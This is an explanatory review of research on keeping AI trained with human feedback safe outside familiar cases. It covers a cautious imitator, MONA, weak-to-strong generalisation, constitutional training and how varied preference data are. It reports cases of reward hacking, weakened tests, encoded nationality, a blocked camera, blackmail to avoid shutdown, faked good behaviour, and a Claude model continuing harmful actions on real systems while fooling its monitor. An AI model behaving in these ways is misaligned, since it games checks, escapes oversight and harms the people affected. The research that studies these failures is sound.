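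K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U is the measure of reward, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant. If the extra instructions take 1,000 bits, the underlying argument gives a penalty of about 693 nats. That is large for a single chatbot reply, but over a million tokens it averages less than 0.001 nats per token.

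The formula doesn't include the length of the task or how safely the people who supplied the data behaved. More data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

No developer can build the idealized imitator, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it. The result is a safety concern if near-maximal reward requires bad behavior, such as taking control of the reward signal, and the agent is capable enough to work this out.

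Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real language model has the same weakness. They used Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the reference policy. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

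The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student often was too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early to establish this pattern, and continuing it then took little more. It also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent only partly succeeded.

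A policy with a 10-nat budget can make an outcome about 22,000 times as likely as it was. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly doesn't answer remarks like the student's, so the agent had probably moved further from the human data than from Mixtral. Comparing the transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated Mixtral's teacher above the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, the teacher was silent no less often with 10 nats and more often with 20.

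This supports the claim that a reward-seeking policy can stay close to an imitator while exploiting simple behavior to which the imitator still gives some probability. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing plans are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward.

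### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy is an imitator that never overestimates how likely people are to do something. Cohen and colleagues (2022) designed one that keeps a set of plausible models of the person it is copying. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any of these models. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

| | Keep the logs | Delete the logs | Ask for help |
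|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 40% | – |
| Model 2 | 70% | 30% | – |
| Model 3 | 100% | 0% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The imitator won't delete the logs if even one plausible model of the person rules it out. As long as the plausible models include the true description of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Cohen and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that a policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never take an action, a policy with a finite budget can't take it either. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

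The imitator drops a model when it becomes too unlikely, and a number called α sets the threshold. If the true model starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, that chance is at most 1%.

The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. The 2022 paper proves that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is at most

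(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

With two actions and the numbers above, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the imitator could ask for help at every step of any realistic task without exceeding it. In practice, it may ask far less often. In a toy example with about half a million possible models, an imitator made restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit.

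Unlike DAgger's guarantee, these results don't require an environment that resets after a failure. An event that would be very unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the bound on its probability falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer for the person. But the results require one of the models to describe the person exactly, and there may be no such model for a real person.

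Nobody has a practical version of this imitator for language models. A developer could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. As with reward models, several networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. The method also requires an available person who knows what to do in the new situation. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best an AI system could achieve.

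### Approving each step instead of rewarding the outcome

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose letting an agent do things that people have never done, as long as an overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high reward later, whether or not anyone understands why. MONA removes this effect:

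Ordinary training: maximize reward for this step + expected reward for all later steps

MONA: maximize reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

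Suppose a coding agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward for the program depends on passing those tests. Weak tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, but the program earns 1.0 with weak tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favors weak tests, with a total of 1.9 against 1.5. When MONA trains the test-writing step, it counts only the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent has no reason to weaken them to earn more for the program.

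Farquhar and colleagues built a similar environment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, and then wrote programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on hidden, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests, although both agents received the same reward for each step. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which they think affected how it learned.

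In their second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched nationality, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor almost never caught this, but the model's performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

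The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task after it detects one box going in. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for extra reward, but a MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead sometimes failed at the task. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored its performance, and even with a lot of noise the researchers could find a planning length that worked without causing reward hacking.

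The approval must not depend on real outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing their approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the results Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural network trained on the grid task. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases. MONA led to no reward hacking and produced the intended behavior in 99.9% of cases. This check confirms what the released data contain, but it isn't an independent replication of the training.

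Heath also replaced the perfect approval with approval from simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behavior. The best run had no reward hacking, but it produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to do the task or to cheat at it. Real overseers make mistakes, so it would be useful to test imperfect approval with full-length training.

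MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the model could write a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers, and a chatbot can flatter a user in one reply. The agent still has an incentive to make a step look better than it is, so the steps have to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate. In an online discussion of *MONA*, one participant argued that it is easier to fool someone about the result of a task that took weeks than about a single step. That seems likely for most tasks, though an overseer may approve a series of reasonable-looking steps without noticing where they lead.

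### Whether developers would pay the price

A developer who uses MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Many companies use reinforcement learning largely to find strategies that people would miss, and a company that limits its systems may lose customers to one that doesn't.

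However, people can often understand a plan they couldn't have come up with, as when a mathematician follows someone else's proof. How much this helps depends on which steps the overseer approves. The safest choice is to approve only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this excludes any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to approve steps that look useful assuming the agent will do the rest. This allows a new strategy as long as the overseer can see why each step helps.

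The overseer can also get help from a research team or a prediction market. That would allow more strategies, but it brings back some of the risk. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the signal without knowing it was there. Debate could also help overseers understand a proposed step, but their approval would be only as reliable as the debate.

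How much a developer loses by keeping a system close to behavior people can foresee also depends on how good the measure of success is. In Go, where the measure is perfect, a developer has little reason to give up surprising moves. When the measure is incomplete, some of the reward given up does not reflect better performance. In the coding experiment, MONA scored lower than ordinary training on the measured reward but higher on the hidden tests. A company without hidden tests would see only the lower score and would probably choose ordinary training.

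This makes it hard to persuade developers to use the method. As long as reward hacking is easy to see, they can monitor the system and correct the reward, which is less burdensome. Once it becomes hard to see, they have little evidence that a safer method is worth its drawbacks. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too low-stakes to need it. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

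A developer could also apply the limit only to the actions that matter most. For example, a coding agent could use any algorithm that passes thorough tests, but need approval for each step that involves customer records or changes who has access to the company's network. This would keep much of the benefit of new strategies, provided the developer can tell in advance which actions are dangerous.

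## Fourth view: rely on what familiar cases teach

Employees can often avoid dangerous actions that nobody has warned them about. A new programmer who has never considered switching off a safety check to silence an error can usually work out that the company wouldn't want it, because they understand what the check is for. On the fourth view, an AI system can learn to do the same, so people don't have to label everything it might do.

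The argument rests on pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text before it receives any human feedback. To predict what people write, it has to learn a good deal about what they mean by words like "honest," "careful" and "broken." Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. Human feedback then only has to show which of the model's existing concepts people want it to apply.

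Identifying the concept behind the graders' verdicts might take few labels. Suppose the model has 1,000 concepts that could explain those verdicts, and each well-chosen label rules out half of those that remain. Ten labels leave about one concept, which the model can then apply to every behavior, including behavior that nobody has judged. If this argument is right, training rarely produces a reward model that is wrong wherever its data are thin, even though the worst-case theorems allow one.

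However, labels can't separate two concepts that agree on every familiar case. "What the user wants" and "what a grader would approve" agree as long as graders make no mistakes, but they disagree about a repair like strategy C if graders can't see what it breaks. If the data include some of the graders' mistakes, the second concept fits the data better. So the fourth view needs evidence that models tend to learn the first concept.

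### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues wanted to know how well people could supervise a model much more capable than themselves. No such model was available in 2023, so they used a small model in place of the people:

1. They trained a small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers to a task.
2. The teacher labeled new examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
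4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect labels.

If the student does better than its teacher, Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (copy trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

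The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the gain varied by task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
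| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when the teacher was nearly as large | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the responses, without the verdicts |

The confidence method made the largest difference. It lets the student keep a high-confidence answer when the teacher's answer differs. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

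Results were worst on reward modeling, the task that matters most for human feedback. Ordinary training on comparisons of ChatGPT responses recovered only about a tenth of what the student could have gained from correct labels. The extra training on responses raised that share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people. They left open why reward modeling was so much harder than the other tasks.

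### When the student copies its teacher's mistakes

Training a student on a teacher's labels doesn't reward it for being right when the teacher is wrong. With unlimited data, the student should learn to copy the teacher perfectly, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw this begin when the student was much larger than the teacher. The student's accuracy on the true labels often rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the data once.

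They also found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%, the student must share the teacher's mistake on at least 15% of questions, which is half of the teacher's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, possibly because one model's errors are hard for another model to predict.

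Newer work supports the idea that pretraining lets a student outperform its teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took 471 snapshots of two language models with about 7 billion parameters from different points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot to predict people's preferences using labels from a teacher model with about 1 billion parameters. The earliest snapshots did worse than the teacher. Later ones overtook it, and then their accuracy leveled off. Success correlated with how easily a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's internal activity, which fits the argument that the labels point to a concept the model already has.

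Yao and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of the leveling off. In their simplified model, the bound on the student's long-run error includes the term

2φ²/μ²

Here φ limits how far the teacher's systematic mistakes distort each training step, and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student toward the correct answer. Doubling the distortion quadruples this term, and more labels from the same teacher don't remove it. In the simulations, very long training also slowly moved the student's error back toward the teacher's.

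It may help a student model to copy what its teacher learned instead of what the teacher does. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a small teacher that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning and scored 51.3 on a competition. Their student already scored 56.7, and training it to imitate the teacher lowered its score to about 50.

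Feng and colleagues then compared the teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning. Suppose this training raised the teacher's probability of taking a step from 10% to 20%, and the student already takes that step 40% of the time. Imitation would pull the student down toward 20%. Their method would instead reward the student for the step because the teacher's probability doubled. With this method, the student's score rose to 63.1. But the teacher had learned from problems with known answers, so its changes were mostly improvements. If a teacher had learned from mistaken human verdicts, the same method would presumably pass on the effect of those mistakes.

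A student can also make mistakes of its own. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) counts cases where a strong model confidently prefers the wrong response while its weak teacher is close to undecided. The paper calls this "blind-spot deception," though its measure doesn't require intent to deceive. These errors correlated most strongly with variation in the strong model's scores, which could serve as a warning sign. They occur where the teacher is least able to help, and a developer who looks only at average accuracy would miss them.

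### How people differ from weak teachers

Burns and colleagues point out that a student model may surpass a small model that teaches it more easily than it would surpass a human teacher. Language models learn to predict human writing, including human mistakes, but nobody trains them to predict the errors of smaller models. A student might therefore copy human errors more easily than a small model's. If so, the experiments make the fourth view look better than it is.

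People also already know the answers to these tasks. The student may have seen similar questions with good answers during pretraining, so training on the labels may only draw out what it learned from them. Nobody has written down whether an entirely new strategy is a good one. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using AlexNet, an older image classifier, to teach models that had learned from images without any labels. The students did much better than AlexNet. But people can still recognize what is in those images, so this doesn't show that a model can apply a human standard where people don't know the answer.

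They also stopped before reinforcement learning, so they didn't test whether a policy would exploit the mistakes that the student still made.

### From easy cases to hard ones

A developer could avoid teaching a model the graders' mistakes by leaving out the cases the graders find hard. Burns and colleagues call this "easy-to-hard generalization." Suppose reviewers judge short patches reliably but do little better than guessing on long ones. Weak-to-strong training uses all their verdicts, including the bad ones, while easy-to-hard training uses only their verdicts on short patches and relies on the model to generalize to long ones. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in 2017 when they dropped the clips that contractors couldn't judge.

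*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a comparable jump. The aim was to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where the model acts by itself, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, with no tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think the model misbehaved largely because the dilemmas differed from this training, so the lessons of familiar cases had not carried over.

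They tried two kinds of additional training data. One showed the model behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the tests. In the other, a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Advice in a single reply is probably easier to judge than a long series of actions. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of test.

| Additional training | Misbehavior |
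|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite to fit written principles | 19% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, using one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader set of tests. This is good evidence that a model can apply a standard learned in one kind of situation to another, but the two kinds differ more in form than in difficulty, since people can tell that blackmail is wrong in either one.

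### Written principles and AI judges

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Most of the benefit disappeared without the rewriting.

Training with written principles goes back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, explains that in this method a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and that further training then reinforces those principles with feedback from an AI judge. People write the principles, but they don't have to see each behavior. A judge given the principle "don't remove a safeguard just to make an error go away" could reject a repair that no human grader has seen. The principles can be very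 general. In a 2023 follow-up study, Kundu and colleagues got some of the benefit of a longer list from the single instruction "do what's best for humanity."

Principles can also settle what examples leave open. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of their behavior before the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. The examples fit both sets of values, just as two concepts can agree on every familiar case, and the specification determined which values each model learned.

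Even fiction can have this effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested how far such training carries over when it rewards good behavior directly. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write realistic conversations that called for them. Each came with criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, while a comparison model received only the usual data. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

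They then limited the conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In one of them, models faced coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly, and the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The improvement is large, though 0.400 is still a poor score.

The conversations themselves weren't responsible for the improvement. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked. The model refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%, but its answers were better when neither model refused. The researchers acknowledge that their evaluations may depend on some of the same underlying traits as the training, such as honesty. The fourth view predicts roughly that, but the overlap would also make the evaluations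 more familiar than their subjects suggest.

### When the wrong lesson spreads

If good behavior in one area can spread to others, so can bad behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model hints about how to reward hack, then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic. The model learned to hack, as they expected. According to their account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, at the same point in training it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors, fake good behavior and sabotage research, none of which the coding tasks required.

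When the researchers presented hacking as acceptable during training, the model still learned to hack, but the other misconduct no longer followed. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat in one way tend to misbehave in others, and that hacking no longer counted as cheating once it was permitted.

This makes mistakes in feedback more harmful. In the earlier example, a reward model that overrated strategy C produced an agent with one bad habit. If the agent understands that C is a cheat, rewarding C may also teach it that cheating is acceptable elsewhere. Developers can't rely on principles alone to prevent this. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

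In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines a failure outside the laboratory. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They disregarded or misread signs that the systems were real.

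Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased in favor of continuing the task. In the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to copies of the model that lacked the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. When the researchers edited the record to make the danger clearer, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

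This is a problem for the fourth view because the model seems to have had the understanding it needed. It could tell real systems from simulated ones when nothing depended on the answer, but it didn't apply that ability when doing so would have meant giving up on the task.

Familiar cases may have contributed to the mistake. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes "this isn't real" is usually right during training. Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the situation wasn't real in about one in 4,000 of its training episodes. Anthropic suggests that training in simulations may bias models toward this conclusion whenever they are unsure. But the behavior became less common as training went on, and the company found no single cause.

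The same reasoning misled an AI monitor, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in that incident. When researchers hid the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions, it flagged about 50%. An AI judge that applies written principles could make the same mistake if it accepts the system's account of the situation.

More varied training did help. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more environments designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only stopping. On a scale where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now considers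 leaving them out a mistake.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two later models did so in 31% and 33%. The later models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

Developers also have to know which situations to test. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution, and its tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this serious. In July 2026, Anthropic had already described a similar problem with its blackmail tests. Models had improved on the original scenarios, but researchers exploring other simulated workplaces found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

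## What behavior the feedback data contain

Developers have to rely more on generalization when people have judged less of an AI's behavior. Published accounts of human feedback describe who wrote the requests, who answered them, and which answers people compared. The most detailed accounts from the leading companies are several years old.

### Who writes the requests and the answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Most of the requests in the training data came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. About 40 contractors wrote answers as demonstrations and ranked answers written by models.

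The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 requests and ranked answers to about 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per request. The researchers used another 31,000 requests for reinforcement learning, and no person judged those answers. The table shows what customers asked for in the ranking data.

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Writing a text | 45.6% |
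| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarizing | 4.2% |
| Classifying | 3.5% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Over 96% of the data was in English. The researchers asked contractors to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear, which removed some of the hardest cases to judge.

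These requests are varied, but an unusual request doesn't always lead to unusual behavior. One of the paper's sample requests is for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, and a model can answer it with an ordinary story. Coverage depends more on the answers than on the requests. Most of the answers that contractors compared came from models that had only learned to imitate human demonstrations, so the answers were probably close to what people write.

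Some kinds of bad behavior were also rare. Contractors recorded whether each answer had specific faults, such as encouraging violence or giving harmful advice. Several of these faults appeared too rarely for Ouyang and colleagues to find a significant difference between their models. The test requests came from the same source as the training requests, so the reward model probably had few examples of these faults to learn from.

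InstructGPT could summarize computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although the training data contained very little of either. This generalization gives some support to the fourth view, but people know how to do these tasks and can recognize when a model does them well.

### How the data change along with the model

Anthropic's researchers collected comparisons during conversations in which a paid worker wrote a message, received two replies, chose one, and continued from there. The data are narrow partly by design. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) recommends collecting feedback on tasks that are "as intuitive and familiar as possible," arguing that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to express in a choice but hard to turn into rules.

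The comparisons came from three stages of the project. For the helpfulness data, workers chose the more helpful reply. For the harmfulness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial model, with an early reward model picking the best of several replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
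| Models trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Only 14% of the comparisons involved models trained by reinforcement learning, and none of those comparisons concerned harmful requests. But adding later comparisons helped. When Bai and colleagues trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on the same number drawn from all three stages, workers clearly preferred the second model.

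The harmfulness data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of a good response to a harmful request, because workers always chose the worse reply. More comparisons of the same kind would not have filled this gap. Early models learned to overreact, for instance by recommending therapy whenever a user sounded displeased. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but beyond the first turn of a conversation, a model could learn almost nothing about how to do this from their data.

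Behavior that is familiar to people can also be missing from a reward model's training data. Anthropic's reward models learned only from replies that models had written. In one test, researchers wrote two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing, and the other was confident and subtly wrong. The reward models scored the wrong one much higher. Bai and colleagues think this may be because it was unlike the replies in the training data.

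Meta collected far more data for its Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540. When the researchers checked 180 examples, they found that the model's answers were often as good as those people had written, so they moved more of the work to comparisons. They gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. The average example was a dialogue of about four turns and 800 tokens, much shorter than the record of a coding agent working for several hours.

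As the model improved, the answers that the reward model had to score changed, and the researchers warn that such changes can quickly reduce a reward model's accuracy. They therefore collected comparisons from the latest versions before each new round of training. To get more varied answers, they took the two answers in each pair from different versions of the model and varied how random the sampling was.

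The next generation of models went through six such rounds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta made the requests more complex as the model improved. Some comparisons also include an edited version of the preferred answer, which ranks above both originals. Editing can add an answer that no model produced, but usually one that a person could have thought of.

Meta and Anthropic both applied a form of the first view, but the data they describe contain mostly text that a person can read in a few minutes. Such data reveal little about how people would label a long series of actions.

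### How similar the answers are

A million comparisons may cover little behavior if the answers are nearly the same. Bai and colleagues worried about this because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. They had workers talk to several versions of the model at once, partly to get more varied answers.

Using several companies' models may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Identical answers score 1, while answers to unrelated requests typically scored 0.1 to 0.2.

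When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

These scores overstate how similar the answers are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain some of the similarity. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so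 we don't know whether those would have been more varied.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and sculptors in 18.4%, followed by pickpockets, weavers, and many rarer images. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

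If a developer drew two of these answers at random, both would mention a river about 65% of the time (0.805 × 0.805). Many of the labels would show which river metaphor people liked better, not whether they would have preferred something else. This case is unusually bad because time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They also found that a change in the prompt reliably increased variety, so the models could produce other answers when asked.

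For the Community Alignment project, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had prepared to reflect different values. For example, one group of users might want a reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" that affirms their faith, while another might prefer a secular reply.

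The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range. The comparison is slightly unfair because people chose from deliberately varied answers, while the models wrote their own. People might also have varied less if they had written the answers.

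More important for preference data, the usual method of sampling a model several times often produces no answer that expresses certain values. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets included at least one answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasized economic and physical security. Annotators given the other sets couldn't choose such an answer. Standard training methods had trouble teaching models the missing preferences from answers sampled this way, even when the answers came from 21 different models.

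Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values." This raised the share of sets of answers that included a traditional one from 15% to 60%, and the share that included one emphasizing security from 30% to 53%. They used this method to collect an open dataset of 233,319 human comparisons.

People comfort each other with religious words every day, and the models could do it too, but ordinary sampling seldom produced such answers. If preference data can leave out behavior this familiar, they are unlikely to include many strategies that no person has tried. Asking for variety may also help less with those strategies, because the model has to devise them before anyone can judge them.

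### Annotators' preference for typical text

When people do see an unusual answer, they may rate it lower for being unusual. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and connect it to psychological research showing that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process.

Researchers measured a text's typicality by the probability that a language model with no human feedback training assigns to it. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

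The effect was moderate. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's typicality relative to its rival multiplied its odds of winning by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on which language model was used to measure typicality. With the lower figure, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival wins about 59% of the time.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that in four other preference datasets, language models not yet trained on human feedback gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not match the answers in each pair for correctness, and good answers may simply be more probable than bad ones.

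Even the HelpSteer result may not be entirely a bias, because clear writing is both easier to predict and more helpful than confused writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that improbable text is often defective and that more random sampling produces incoherence more reliably than novelty. Length could matter too. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reversed which of two answers was longer in 300 comparisons and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of annotators' advantage over chance in picking the better answer. Users of *compar:IA* (2026), a French government site for comparing chatbots, may also be swayed by style and by how quickly an answer appears.

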